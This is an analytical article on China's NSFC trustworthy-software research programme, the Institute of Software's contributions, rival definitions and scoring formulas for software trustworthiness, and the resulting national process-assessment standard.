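# The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software and China's trustworthy software programme

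## What was China's trustworthy software programme, and what did it deliver?

At the end of 2007, the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, opened a ten-year programme called "Fundamental Research for Trustworthy Software" (可信软件基础研究). The programme's leaders used "trustworthy" to describe software whose behaviour and results always match what people expect, and which keeps providing its service when disturbed. The Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS), a state research institute that opened in Beijing in 1985, was one of many participants and did not lead the programme. Its clearest contribution is a national standard for assessing a program's trustworthiness from evidence that developers record during development.

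NSFC calls this type of funding a "major research plan" (重大研究计划). Scientists propose their own topics for ordinary grants, but in a major research plan NSFC sets the theme first and then funds a group of projects, from several disciplines, that serve one goal. These plans usually last six to eight years, according to 陈 (2003), *国家自然科学基金“网络与信息安全”重大研究计划的基本思考*, an account of an earlier plan on network security.

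### Motives, and a confusing word

The closing review, *“可信软件基础研究”重大研究计划结题综述* (何, 单 and colleagues, 2018), gives two reasons for starting the programme. Programs had grown so large that developers released them with defects, some known and some not. Programs had also moved from closed, stable settings onto the internet, where strangers can interfere and nobody controls all the parts. The review also cites an estimate by the US standards agency NIST that software failures cost the United States about 0.6% of its GDP each year.

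Their first example is the European rocket Ariane 5. On its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, the software of the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's position and attitude, failed while converting a number from one format to another. The rocket exploded about 40 seconds after launch. Nobody had attacked the software or altered its code; it ran as written but was unsuited to the flight.

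Chinese uses the same word, 可信, for a second field, trusted computing (可信计算), which would not have helped Ariane 5. Trusted computing starts from a piece of hardware that is hard to tamper with, usually a small chip called the trusted platform module. As the machine starts, each piece of code takes a digital fingerprint of the next piece before handing over control, and the chip stores the fingerprints. Anyone who knows the correct fingerprints can compare them with the stored ones to find out whether somebody has changed the code.

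*信息安全综述* (沈, 张 and colleagues, 2007), a survey with a co-author from ISCAS, treats trusted computing as a part of information security, alongside cryptography and network security. 卿 (2008), also at ISCAS, writes in *可信计算的研究进展概述* that the main aim of trusted computing is to give information systems a reliable and secure environment to run in. Trusted computing also has its own national standards, and the Beijing University of Technology (BJUT) credits a series of them to the team of its professor Shen Changxiang.

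A machine can therefore pass every trusted computing check and still run a program full of mistakes, and a program without mistakes can run on a machine that an intruder controls. Users need protection against both, so it was reasonable for NSFC to include trusted computing in the trustworthy software programme. But a paper or standard with 可信 in its title may therefore belong to either field, whoever funded it. English names are no more reliable. NSFC called the programme "Basic research on high confidence software" in its *2008 Annual Report*.

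### Design and money

NSFC's departments of information sciences, mathematical and physical sciences, and management sciences organised the programme together. NSFC included management sciences because it wanted research on how teams run software projects and control their risks, as well as on code. In its first call for proposals, *重大研究计划“可信软件基础研究”2007年度项目指南*, NSFC divided the subject into four scientific questions.

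1. Measurement and modelling: how defects bear on trustworthiness, and how to put numbers on properties as unlike as correctness, reliability and security, which may also conflict with one another. Research on risk and on the development process came under this question.
2. Construction and verification: how to write down what a program must do, settle conflicts between requirements, design and compile the program, and then test it or prove mathematically that it meets its specification. The mathematical techniques go by the name of formal methods.
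3. Evolution and control: how to watch a program while it runs, diagnose its faults and repair it without stopping it, given that both the software and its surroundings change after release.
4. Trusted environments: the theory of how trust passes from hardware to software, the design of trusted platforms and virtual machines, and methods for testing trusted computing products.

Grants came in three types. The table shows NSFC's plans for 2007 alongside the number of projects that 何 and colleagues count over the whole ten years.

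| Type of project | Purpose | Planned for 2007 | Funded in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fostering (培育项目) | A promising idea that needs more exploration | About 40, at 500,000 yuan or more each | 73 |
| Key support (重点支持项目) | A strong idea with good groundwork and a larger contribution to the programme's aims | About 5, at 2 to 3 million yuan each | 24 |
| Integrating (集成项目) | A direction that decides whether the programme meets its aims | None | 5 |

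The first two types ran for three years, and the 2007 budget was about 33 million yuan. In 2008, NSFC received 216 applications and approved 29, fewer than one in seven, for a total of 32.8 million yuan. The grants were a standard size for their kind. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* summarises the calls for 2026, in which a fostering project is still worth about 600,000 yuan and a key support project about 2.8 million.

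Neither the 2007 call nor the closing review gives a budget for the ten years. The nearest published figure is in *2008年度国家自然科学基金申请与评审综述*, where 王 and 孟 (2009), two members of NSFC's planning staff, report that NSFC had started eight major research plans in the then-current five-year period and given each 150 million yuan. They do not list the eight, but the trustworthy software programme had begun by then and belonged to that period. The figure is only an estimate for this programme, but it is plausible. At the middle of the 2007 price range, 24 key support projects would cost 60 million yuan, and 73 fostering projects at the minimum would cost 36.5 million, leaving a little over 50 million for the five integrating projects. For comparison, NSFC spent 37.07 billion yuan on 58,800 projects in 2025 (Li, 2026).

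The timetable had three overlapping phases. Researchers were to lay the theoretical foundations between 2008 and 2011 and develop the main techniques between 2008 and 2012. Between 2010 and 2013 they were to assemble the tools in two test environments and demonstrate them. The target for embedded software, which runs inside a device such as a spacecraft, was a highly trustworthy core module of about 10,000 lines of code. The target for network applications in finance and government was about a million lines.

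Those two figures are the plan's most concrete targets. 何 and colleagues state that the programme reached its scientific goals, but they do not give the size of any module or application that researchers built. Their review therefore does not show whether the programme met either target.

### Leadership, and who wrote the record

A guiding expert group (指导专家组) chose the priorities and supervised the projects, partly through 29 meetings at which grant holders reported to one another. The researcher most closely associated with the programme is He Jifeng (何), a computer scientist at East China Normal University in Shanghai who had earlier worked in Oxford University's Programming Research Group. His co-authors on the closing review came from East China Normal University, the State Information Center, the National University of Defense Technology and NSFC's own department of information sciences.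 None of them listed ISCAS as an affiliation.

Nanjing University led the integrating project, which was to combine the results into a common theory, a platform and a set of demonstrations. Other universities took on parts of it. One part, *无限状态系统的验证问题研究*, ran at Shanghai Jiao Tong University from February 2013 to December 2016, three years past the end of the original timetable. It dealt with the verification of systems that have infinitely many possible states, and was purely theoretical, unlike the demonstrations, which involved spacecraft and tax offices.

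The people who ran or funded the programme have written most of its history. Three of the closing review's eight authors worked for the funder. The English-language account, *The Fundamental Research for Trustworthy Software* (He, 2023), is a 79-page book edited by He Jifeng. *NSFC 形式化方法领域基金项目申请资助情况分析* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) later analysed NSFC's spending on formal methods, including this programme, and three of its six authors had also co-written the closing review. These insiders know what happened, and much of what they report is probably right, but they had good reason to present the programme well, so it is worth checking what each claimed gain is compared with.

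### The output

NSFC funded 102 projects. 何 and colleagues credit their participants with 2,641 journal papers, 236 Chinese patents (out of 433 applications) and 12 national science and technology prizes. That is about 26 papers per project, and most projects were small three-year grants. The reviewers place 1,046 of the papers in "authoritative" international journals and 732 in core Chinese ones, which leaves about a third in neither class. They do not explain how they decided which papers belonged to the programme. Authors often acknowledge several grants in one paper, so the total is better read as the output of the people involved than as the result of this funding alone.

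Not all Chinese work on trustworthy software depended on NSFC. In *基于网络的可信软件大规模协同开发与演化* (2014), 王, 尹 and colleagues, including an ISCAS researcher, proposed a model of trustworthy software based on evidence from its development, sharing and use. Their money came from the 863 programme, the state's fund for high technology.

The reviewers describe a "leap" (跨越) for each of the four scientific questions, for example from scattered measures of single properties to a systematic one. The more definite results include what the reviewers call China's first index system for evidence about software and its development, a national standard for measuring the trustworthiness of the software process, and the discovery of a security weakness in an international specification for trusted platform modules.

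These results are hard to trace to their sources. The review has ten references, two of which are internal NSFC reports. For the national standard on software development, it cites a paper on the history of trusted computing. It lists the results on trusted computing under "construction and verification of trustworthy software", and the tools for constructing and verifying embedded software under "trusted environments". The two headings look swapped, a small slip that shows how easily even specialists confuse the two senses of 可信.

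### META-T

The main theoretical contribution is META-T, a general framework for deciding how far to rely on a piece of software and how to improve it. It covers both the "subject" (主体), meaning the people who must rely on the software, with their goals and budget, and the "object" (客体), meaning the software and the setting in which it runs.

On the subject's side the work goes through six steps. 何 and colleagues name them but do not define them. Going by the names, an engineer who had to vouch for the braking software of a train might proceed like this:

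1. Choose the points (选点). The engineer picks the parts and properties where failure would do most harm, such as the routine that calculates the stopping distance.
2. Frame them (加框). She fixes the limits within which the routine must behave: the range of speeds, say, and the longest delay that is still safe.
3. Collect evidence (证据). This could be test records, mathematical proofs, inspection reports or data from trains in service.
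4. Judge (判定). She decides whether the evidence shows that the routine stays within its limits.
5. Assess (评估). She combines the separate judgements into a verdict on the software as a whole, measured against the goals and the money available.
6. Evolve (演化). Where the verdict falls short, developers change the software, and the evidence has to keep up with the change.

On the object's side, the engineer studies how the software is used, looks for problems in a model of it and decides on remedies. She then uses the evidence to judge whether each new version deserves more reliance than the last. Under META-T, a team can rely on formal proof, experience, ordinary engineering practice or a mixture, depending on the level of trust it needs and its budget. META-T has no formula for turning evidence into a score, and two competent teams could follow all six steps and reach different verdicts.

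The reviewers report uses of META-T in spacecraft, train control, and tax and payment systems, and they judge it more systematic and more practical than the "3E framework" of the US National Academies. They give no reference for that framework but probably mean the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), which rests on explicit claims, evidence and expertise. Its central point is that calling a system dependable is useful only after specifying what the system should bring about and in what environment. Choosing and framing points in META-T looks like much the same idea, though META-T adds an explicit place for budgets and for later versions of the software. The reviewers' ranking is an opinion, because they describe no case in which anyone tried both frameworks on the same system.

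### The software in use

The best-documented change of practice was in spaceflight. Researchers drew up a scoring standard for accepting spacecraft software, and according to 何 and colleagues, the final review before delivery moved from a qualitative verdict to graded scores. The researchers also developed tools, including SpecChecker, which checks C programs against the space industry's safety rules. The reviewers write that this work played an important part in the Chang'e lunar missions. The claim of changed practice is stronger than most because inspectors can apply a written standard, but there is no count of the faults they found before and after adopting it.

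In rail, the main product was a controller chip for the network that links a train's onboard equipment. It replaced foreign chips, and one class of device had gone into mass production by 2018. A second product, a prototype system that helps heavy freight locomotives save energy, had run on real trains for more than twelve months. Both are engineering successes if the description is accurate, but replacing imports and saving energy are not measures of trustworthiness. The reviewers do not say how often the new or old equipment failed.

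Researchers modelled electronic tax systems as networks showing which parts of the software call which others, and used the model to monitor how the software and its users behaved. Earlier assessments had looked only at program code. From 2012 tax authorities applied the results to more than 1,000 versions of their systems, and for four years running there was no major incident such as large-scale errors in tax returns or failed payments to the treasury. The programme existed to produce outcomes like this, but the reviewers don't say how common such incidents were before 2012. If they were rare, four years without one would have been likely even without the research.

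The reviewers' largest claim is about Alipay, the Chinese payment service. Researchers developed a way of authenticating users by their behaviour, and the reviewers say that the resulting risk controls served more than 400 million Alipay users with verified names. They put the loss rate at 0.9 yuan per 100,000, which they say is over 200 times lower than the best international level. They do not say which foreign company or study supplied the comparison, or how much of the low rate was due to the programme.

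Alipay, by contrast, attributes its low losses to AlphaRisk, its own fraud-detection system, and gives a rate of less than 0.64 in 10 million (Glenbrook, *Alipay Unveils Enhanced AI-Powered Risk Engine AlphaRisk to Safeguard Businesses*). This is more than a hundred times lower again, so either losses fell steeply or the two figures measure different things. Help Net Security's *Alipay enhances its AI-powered risk engine to protect businesses amid accelerating digitization* dates the company's full refund guarantee to 2005, two years before the programme began, so Alipay had a strong financial reason to fight fraud regardless of NSFC. The academic work may well have contributed to Alipay's controls, but neither side has published anything that separates its effect from that of the company's own work.

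### What was left undone

何 and colleagues are franker about the problems that remained. They write that some basic questions in the field had been open for more than 40 years, with progress but no good solution. Proposals to work on these questions tend not to get funded because assessors find too little new in them. The reviewers asked NSFC to try rolling grants for such long and difficult topics, and to run a ten-year successor programme on intelligent software.

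They also asked for a state-backed platform where researchers could share data and tools for trustworthy software. NSFC had included a similar plan in the 2007 call, under which the programme's test environment would also be used to collect and share data and tools. The programme produced tools, a set of benchmark tests and several platforms for particular industries, but its leaders were still asking for a common platform ten years after the call.

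## What did Chinese researchers mean by trustworthy software?

Chinese researchers never agreed on one definition of trustworthy software. Four definitions recur in their papers: trustworthy software does what people expect; it has a certain set of properties; it comes with evidence that supports relying on it; or it has the qualities that make a person worth trusting. These definitions overlap, and several researchers combined them, but the same program can meet one and fail another.

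### Expectation

The NSFC programme defined trustworthy software as software that behaves as people expect even when disturbed. This definition rests on a broader idea of trustworthiness, which 何 and colleagues apply to anything whose behaviour and results people can predict as it pursues a given goal.

This definition covers failures that had very different technical causes but all let down people who relied on the software. Besides the coding mistake in Ariane 5, the reviewers mention the Tokyo Stock Exchange, where trading stopped in November 2005 after a faulty software upgrade, and the WannaCry attack, in which malicious software hit 200,000 computers in 2017.

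The definition's weak point is the word "people" (人们), which the reviewers do not explain. A tax authority may expect its software to record everything a taxpayer does on the site, while the taxpayer expects it to record only the tax return. No program can satisfy both, and the definition gives no rule for choosing between them. META-T helps a little, because assessors begin with the goals and budget of particular users, but somebody still has to decide which users to consider. Predictability is not enough either, since a program that loses users' files every Friday is predictable.

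The definition also doesn't require anyone to write the expectations down, and nobody can test software against unwritten expectations. NSFC treated this as a research problem. In *重大研究计划“可信软件基础研究”2007年度项目指南*, it asked for ways to find out what trustworthiness users need and to state it in formal terms. Written requirements make testing possible, but they can be wrong, so a program may meet all of them and still be unsuited to its job.

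### Attributes

Other researchers defined trustworthiness by listing properties. Chen, Wang and Dong (2003), in *High Confidence Software Engineering Technologies*, did so four years before the programme began. All three worked at the National University of Defense Technology, and Wang Ji later co-wrote the programme's closing review. They list six properties:

- Reliability: the software runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment.
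- Safety: running it does not lead to danger or disaster.
- Security: it keeps data confidential, intact, available and authentic.
- Survivability: it keeps working under attack or after a failure, and restores all its services within a set time.
- Fault tolerance: it keeps working when the hardware or the surroundings go wrong.
- Real-time performance: it responds within a set time.

Few programs need all six properties. Chen and colleagues call a property critical if losing it would cause intolerable damage, as with safety in the control software of a nuclear power station. They call a system "high confidence" only if its developers can demonstrate that it has the critical properties.

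A German group drew up a similar list at about the same time. In *Trustworthy software systems* (2006), Becker, Hasselbring and colleagues at the TrustSoft graduate school name five parts: correctness, safety, quality of service (which covers performance, reliability and availability), security and privacy. Both lists contain reliability, safety and security, but only the German one includes privacy. The two groups also classify some items differently. Chen and colleagues, for example, count fault tolerance as a property of trustworthy software, whereas the German group treats it as a means of making software more robust. Both groups drew on the same set of properties and differed in the details, so the disagreements did not divide a Chinese school from a Western one.

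Properties are easier to check than expectations, but they can conflict. Chen and colleagues point out that fault tolerance often interferes with real-time performance. For example, a flight computer that runs each calculation three times and compares the answers can still get the right result if one run goes wrong, but it takes longer to answer. The researchers saw no theory that could guide such compromises.

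The same difficulty arises when somebody wants a single score. In an invented example, program A scores 0.9 for reliability and 0.3 for security, and program B scores 0.6 for both. An equally weighted average gives both programs 0.6. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, gives A about 0.52 and B 0.6.

With the average, gaining a tenth of a point on reliability always makes up for losing a tenth on security, however low the security score already is. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving the other, and a zero for either makes the total zero. The choice between these rules cannot be settled mathematically. A bank might reject program A whatever its total score, because no amount of reliability makes up for weak security in a payment system. It would then need a minimum score for each property as well as a total.

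### A published formula

Tao Hongwei and Chen Yixiang spent more than a decade on such rules. Their method is to state first how a sensible score should behave and then to look for a formula that behaves that way. In Tao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Attributes Oriented Software Trustworthiness Measure Based on Axiomatic Approaches*, the requirements number seven:

1. The total is never negative.
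2. The attribute scores stay in reasonable proportion to one another.
3. The total does not fall when an attribute improves.
4. Further improvement of the same attribute brings no increasing returns.
5. The total responds to each attribute according to its weight, and especially to the weakest critical one.
6. Attributes can make up for one another, but only to some extent.
7. If every attribute reaches the user's minimum, so does the total, and the total never exceeds the best attribute.

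The formula treats "critical" attributes, which the software must have, separately from the rest:

T = (α·C^(−ρ) + β·N^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ)

Here T is the total, C is the combined score of the critical attributes, and N is the combined score of the others. The weights α and β add up to 1, and α is the larger. The number ρ is positive, and the higher it is, the less a good N can make up for a bad C. Economists use the same form to describe how far one input, such as machinery, can replace another, such as labour.

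To find N, the assessor raises each non-critical score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which gives a weighted geometric mean. To find C, the assessor groups critical attributes that tend to rise together, combines the scores within each group by a rule closer to an ordinary average, and multiplies the group scores in the same way as for N. A final factor, (lowest group score ÷ 10)^ε, lowers C further when one group is weak, by an amount that depends on ε.

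Tao and colleagues applied the formula to 23 pieces of spacecraft software, which ten experts had graded, and published the scores for 11 of them. The new formula corrects an obvious fault in the team's three earlier ones, which could give software a total lower than its lowest attribute score. Software no. 6 scored at least 5.90 out of 10 on every attribute, but the earlier formulas gave it totals of 4.97, 3.99 and 5.00. The new one gives it 7.35.

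Software no. 7 scored 4.63 for reliability and safety, the lowest of the 11 programs. A plain weighted average of its nine scores would be 7.45, and the formula lowers this by about half a point, to 6.94. That is a mild penalty for such a serious weakness, and a reader who saw only the total couldn't tell where the weakness was.

The team used the formula to calculate totals from expert opinions. They call this an empirical validation, but they did not check whether software with higher totals failed less often in space. They also compare the formula with five others against seven requirements of their own, and it is the only one to meet them all. Meeting at least one of those requirements means little, because their proof that the attributes stay in proportion relies only on every score lying between a fixed minimum and 10. Any formula would meet that requirement if its users accepted the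 same limits.

Tao and colleagues also write that meeting the seven requirements only makes a formula a candidate, and that they have no method for choosing ρ, ε and the similar numbers used within the groups. Two assessors could therefore agree on every attribute and still get different totals. In *Toward a Preliminary Framework for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Software*, Boland, Cleraux and Fong of the US agency NIST ask whether anyone can measure trustworthiness at all. They allow that there may be several ways to express it in numbers.

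The choice of attributes is also odd. Only one of the nine in the spacecraft test, "reliability and safety", describes the running program, and it carries 15% of the weight. The other 85% goes to attributes such as testing, design, configuration management (keeping track of versions and changes) and outside evaluation, which are reasons to believe that software has good properties rather than properties of the software itself.

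### Evidence

王, 尹 and colleagues made such reasons part of the definition. Textbooks define software as a program and its documents. The team's 2014 model defines trustworthy software as a program and its evidence, with documents as one form of evidence. The evidence should support the seven properties that the German group had named, counting the three under quality of service separately. The team added people's subjective judgement of the software to this list.

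They reached this view by way of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve. Traditional methods, they argue, rest on two assumptions: that quality comes from careful design and construction, and that defects come from human error during that work. Open-source projects had produced good software with looser organisation, by releasing versions often and correcting them as users responded. If quality grows after release, an assessor who looks only at the development stage will miss much of it. The model therefore has three sources of evidence:

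- Development: the quality of the code in each version, how efficiently the team deals with defects, and how the developers work.
- Sharing: downloads, rankings and the level of activity around the software on the sites that distribute it.
- Use: reports from users and test laboratories, and records of the software in operation.

The team built a development platform called Trustie, with a scale of six levels for grading software.

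| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | Nobody has found any evidence |
| 1 | Available | The software is accessible and works as its provider describes |
| 2 | Verified | The provider documents its trustworthiness attributes, and evaluators can verify them |
| 3 | Applied | There are also verifiable cases of successful use |
| 4 | Assessed | An authoritative agency has also assessed it against a specific standard |
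| 5 | Proved | There is also a formal proof of the stated attributes |

Readers can tell from a program's level on this scale what kind of evidence supports it, which they couldn't tell from a single score. "Unknown" also describes an untested program more accurately than a low score would. But the scale has no level for a program with plenty of evidence that is all bad.

The fixed order is also a problem. A small new program with a complete mathematical proof cannot reach level 5 until somebody has used it successfully and an agency has assessed it. The team noticed this in spaceflight, where software must be highly trustworthy before its first mission, and suggested counting a successful simulation as use. That is sensible, but it gives "applied" different meanings in different industries.

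Evidence from sharing is the weakest of the three. Downloads measure popularity, and many people can download a program before anyone discovers a flaw in it. 王, 尹 and colleagues accept that this evidence is subjective and influenced by fashion, but consider it often more direct and persuasive in practice. By mid-2012 they had collected more than 61,000 software components and services from outside sources. They do not report how many reached each level, or whether those at the higher levels caused fewer problems.

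### Social trust

The harshest criticism of this work came from Tsinghua University, in Yang, Luo and Gul's *The Concept Model of Software Trustworthiness Based on Trust Theory of Sociology* (2019). They write that decades of research had brought neither a shared understanding of trustworthiness nor substantial progress. In their view, many scholars had merely relabelled old work on software quality and development as "trustworthy".

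Yang and colleagues compare six definitions, all from international or foreign bodies. Some describe behaviour. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, considers a thing trustworthy if it always acts as expected for its intended purpose. The US National Research Council adds that it must do so despite disruptions, human mistakes, attacks and errors in its own design. Other definitions, such as the German group's, list attributes. Yang and colleagues plotted the attributes each definition covers and concluded that the definitions contradict one another.

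That conclusion is too strong. A list with privacy and a list without it differ in scope, but they contradict each other only if both are meant to be complete. The programme's definition is not among the six, although the two behavioural ones combined are very close to it. Yang and colleagues also cite a survey from 2010 for the lack of progress, when the programme had barely started.

They are right about the vocabulary. The Chinese word 安全 can mean both safety and security, so authors need a separate term for safety. Chen and colleagues used 可靠安全性, Wang, Yin and colleagues used 保险性, and Yang and colleagues themselves use 保全性. The charge of relabelling is also partly justified, since configuration management and testing, which weigh heavily in the spacecraft scores, are ordinary software engineering.

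The programme may have funded this attack on its own field. Yang and colleagues acknowledge an NSFC "key project" (重点项目), number 90818021. Under the 2007 call, applicants for the programme's key support grants had to choose that label on the form, and the call also invited work based on social models of trust. The grant therefore probably belonged to the programme, though the label does not prove it, because NSFC also awards key projects outside its major research plans.

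Their alternative begins with trust between people. Sociologists, they report, explain a person's trustworthiness mainly by four qualities: ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability. Together these account for 91.8% of the definitions of interpersonal trust that refer to the trusted person's character. Yang and colleagues merge predictability into integrity and look for the equivalent of each quality in software:

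- Ability becomes correctness, reliability and security, together with compliance with laws and industry standards.
- Benevolence becomes "identity": the source code has a clear and honest origin.
- Integrity becomes the consistency of results, whether the software runs normally or breaks down. Because they regard this as part of security, they drop it as a separate item.

Under this definition, trustworthiness is how far evidence about identity, standards and ability convinces whoever judges the software, in a stated environment and period, even under interference or attack. The definition partly continues earlier work, since it combines attributes, evidence and resistance to disturbance.

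Yang and colleagues' new ideas come from comparing programs to people, and the comparison is shaky. A benevolent person wants to do others good, but a program can harm its users even when the origin of its code is perfectly clear, as when a company writes every line of a spying program itself. Yang and colleagues even list heavy use of open-source code alongside stolen code and hackers' code, whereas Wang, Yin and colleagues had taken open source as their model. Yang and colleagues also switch from the moral meaning of "integrity" to a technical one. They leave out ease of use because nobody should distrust a person for being ugly or disabled. But a confusing screen on an infusion pump can lead a nurse to give the wrong dose, and a hospital would be right not to rely on that pump.

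Their better idea is to measure trustworthiness by loss, meaning the money or work that users must spend because the software falls short. Two programs may have the same accuracy rate even though one's errors waste a few minutes and the other's lose a fortune. Loss also allows unlike things to be measured in one unit, which is the main purpose of the team's companion paper, *A Unified Measurement Solution of Software Trustworthiness Based on Social-to-Software Framework*.

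They tested the idea on Adobe Flash Player, a program for playing video and animation in web browsers. For identity, a code-checking tool found material from three other programs, and they converted this finding into a loss of $16,400. They converted a score of 7.8 out of 10 for standards into $50,000, and ability came to $40,000. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the total is 0.1 × 16,400 + 0.3 × 50,000 + 0.6 × 40,000 = $40,640.

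The figure for ability is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Yang and colleagues calculate a security coefficient of about 0.52, and in their conversion table a value between 0.5 and 0.8 represents a loss of $200,000 to $500,000. The reliability coefficient represents a loss of $10,000. They could get a combined figure of $40,000 for ability only if security had less than a sixth of the weight, and they mention no such weighting. They do not justify the weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 either. Because they add the three parts, a good result for one can hide a bad result for another, just as in a plain average.

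Yang and colleagues conclude that the test proves their model effective, and write that results for several programs broadly matched reality. But they give no actual losses to compare with the $40,640, so the test shows only that the figure can be calculated, not that it is accurate. They also do not specify who would bear that loss or over what period.

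## What did the Institute of Software contribute?

ISCAS's clearest contribution is the national standard. It follows an idea that three ISCAS researchers had set out ten years earlier, in 2009, that assessors can judge software by how it was developed. Other ISCAS groups worked on trusted computing, a shared software development platform and formal methods, partly with money from outside the programme.

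### Standing and grants

ISCAS is a large institute with many separate groups. A profile published by RISC-V International, the body behind an open processor design, lists departments for basic, high-technology and applied research, a software development division and several other units. The programme's closing review, which was written by people outside ISCAS, seldom names the institution behind a result, so readers have to piece together ISCAS's share from its own papers.

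*Process trustworthiness as a capability indicator for measuring and improving software trustworthiness* (Yang, Wang and Li, 2009) contains the most useful acknowledgement. All three authors worked at ISCAS's Laboratory for Internet Software Technologies. They thank NSFC for grant 90718042 without naming the programme. The grant probably came from the programme, because the research began in January 2008, just after the programme opened, and the number follows the same pattern as 90818021, the Tsinghua grant that probably belonged to the programme. The third digit seems to indicate the year.

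It is less clear who held the grant. The acknowledgement shows that the grant supported the paper, not who led the project, and Yang, Wang and Li describe a collaboration between six research units from different countries. ISCAS may well have led the project, but the paper doesn't confirm it. The three also thank two other state funds, the 863 and 973 programmes. Their 863 grant, 2007AA010303, is two numbers away from one that paid for the Trustie platform, so the process research may owe as much to the 863 programme as to NSFC.

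### The process as an indicator

Yang, Wang and Li wanted to use records of reviews, tests and staffing to estimate how likely a team was to produce trustworthy software. These records exist long before the program is finished, so a team could find problems while they are easier to correct.

They compared eight existing standards and methods, most of which dealt only with security or with security and safety. The Trusted Software Methodology, an American method, was the closest to their aims. Its developers came from AT&T, the defence company Martin Marietta and the US National Security Agency. *A Process-Oriented Methodology for Assessing and Improving Software Trustworthiness* (Amoroso, Taylor and colleagues, 1994) summarised the method after five years of research. It has 44 "trust principles", which are generally accepted rules of software engineering and security, and six classes for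 grading how well a project follows them.

ISCAS therefore did not invent the idea of judging software by how it is developed. Yang, Wang and Li adopted the American definition of software trustworthiness as the "degree of confidence that the software satisfies its requirements". They defined process trustworthiness as the degree of confidence that a process will produce such software.

Their own step was to combine the American principles with CMMI, a widely used model of good practice in software development. CMMI divides the work into 22 "process areas", such as risk management and configuration management. In their view, CMMI lists what an organisation should do but not how to do it, and pays no special attention to trustworthiness. They proposed attaching the relevant trust principles to each process area and creating new areas for principles that fitted nowhere. The resulting areas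 fall into three groups:

- Assurance areas deal with the people and resources behind the software, including the risk that a developer is incompetent or malicious.
- Monitoring areas deal with management, such as controlling risks and checking progress, cost and quality.
- Engineering areas deal with requirements, design, code and testing, often with the help of formal methods.

Yang, Wang and Li also report 154 measures for these three sides of development. Of these, 51 concern the products of the work, 70 the activities and 33 the people and resources. Almost half measure cost or schedule rather than quality. A late or expensive project may be a warning sign, since teams under pressure cut corners, but plenty of good software is also late and expensive.

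The paper contains definitions and a design for a software tool, which the researchers call preliminary. They do not test whether software from a highly rated process fails less often. Another paper in the same conference volume, *Trustworthy Software Development Processes* (Wang, Garousi and colleagues, 2009), has some evidence on that point. Douglas Buettner of The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit, compared the development of flight software for several satellites.

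In his "Project A", managers short of time and money dropped peer reviews, and the team did not test every unit of code. The software failed its first attempt at formal qualification. A later, more careful round of unit testing found 141 further defects, 18 of which required changes to operating procedures or databases. The "Project B" team learned from this experience. It had better reviews and outside unit testing, and qualification testers found few defects. But Project B also had two test systems with real hardware, against one for Project A, so the low number of defects cannot be credited to the reviews alone. The comparison is good evidence that neglecting the process does harm, but weaker evidence that following it carefully guarantees a good program.

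### From measurements to a level

An overall rating of a software process has to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a defect count, a manager's opinion and the experience of the staff, and little of it is exact. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2010) addressed both problems in *A fuzzy-based method for evaluating the trustworthiness of software processes*, using two established techniques, fuzzy sets and the analytic hierarchy process.

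A fuzzy set allows partial membership, unlike an ordinary set, in which a review is either good or not. An assessor who thinks a review was between poor and fair can therefore count it as half "low" and half "medium". The analytic hierarchy process is a way of finding weights. The assessor compares the items two at a time and states how much more important one is than the other, instead of choosing all the weights at once.

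An invented example shows how the techniques work together in their simplest form.

1. Compare the items. The assessor judges testing to be twice as important as code review and four times as important as staff experience, and review three times as important as experience.
2. Calculate the weights. For each item, she multiplies its three ratios, counting 1 for the comparison with itself, and takes the cube root. Testing gets the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. Review gets about 1.14 and experience about 0.44. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12.
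3. Grade each item. She spreads her judgement of each item over the levels low, medium and high.
4. Combine the grades. She multiplies each grade by the item's weight, adds up the columns and picks the level with the highest total.

| Item | Weight | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0.56 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Code review | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Staff experience | 0.12 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
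| Whole process | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The comparisons in step 1 do not quite agree, because two of them imply a value of six (two times three) for the third, and the assessor said four. People often contradict themselves this way. The analytic hierarchy process has a check for whether the contradictions are too large, and here they are small.

The process narrowly rates "high", even though its code reviews were poor. If the assessor had given review the same weight as testing, using weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the result would have been "medium". Fuzzy grades are an honest way to record doubt about the data, but the final label leaves out that doubt, so a careful assessor would report the whole bottom row.

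Users of Zhang, Shu and colleagues' method can define the levels themselves. This suits a company that wants to track its own projects, but two companies could use the same label for processes of very different quality. The team's case study illustrates how to apply the method and can show that the calculation is workable. Researchers would have to follow many projects after release and count the failures to show that the levels predict anything.

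Related ISCAS models have the same gap. Yu, Wang and Yang (2009), in *The trustworthiness metric model of software process quality based-on life circle*, measured the process through its products, actions and entities, and reported from case studies that their model could also identify risks during development. Yu, Wang and Yang (2010) combined pairwise weights with fuzzy scores and offered one example as proof that the model was valid and objective. One example can't prove that, and weights drawn from personal judgements are not objective in any strong sense.

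### The national standard

The China National Standardization Administration published *Trustworthiness assessment for software process and artifact* (GB/T 37970-2019) on 30 August 2019, and it took effect on 1 March 2020. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies don't have to follow. ISCAS is listed first among the ten organisations that drafted it, ahead of China's electronics standardisation institute, Nanjing University and several companies. The last of the 13 named drafters is Wang Qing, presumably the co-author of the ISCAS papers.

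The resemblance is strong. The drafters begin by stating that quality is formed in the process, as Li Mingshu and Wang Qing did at the start of a paper on software quality management in the journal *电子学报*. The principles for the process cover CMMI's 22 areas and add the trustworthiness of the "entities" involved, as in the 2009 paper.

In a draft English translation, the drafters write that trustworthiness is "not a new quality feature". They treat it as a measure of how far familiar qualities such as functionality, security, maintainability and reliability meet users' needs. In doing so, they concede part of the Tsinghua critics' complaint that researchers had relabelled old work on quality. Their definition also differs slightly from the 2009 one, which concerned confidence, because a program can meet every need before anybody has evidence that it does. The drafters connect confidence with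 meeting needs by requiring evidence from the whole of development.

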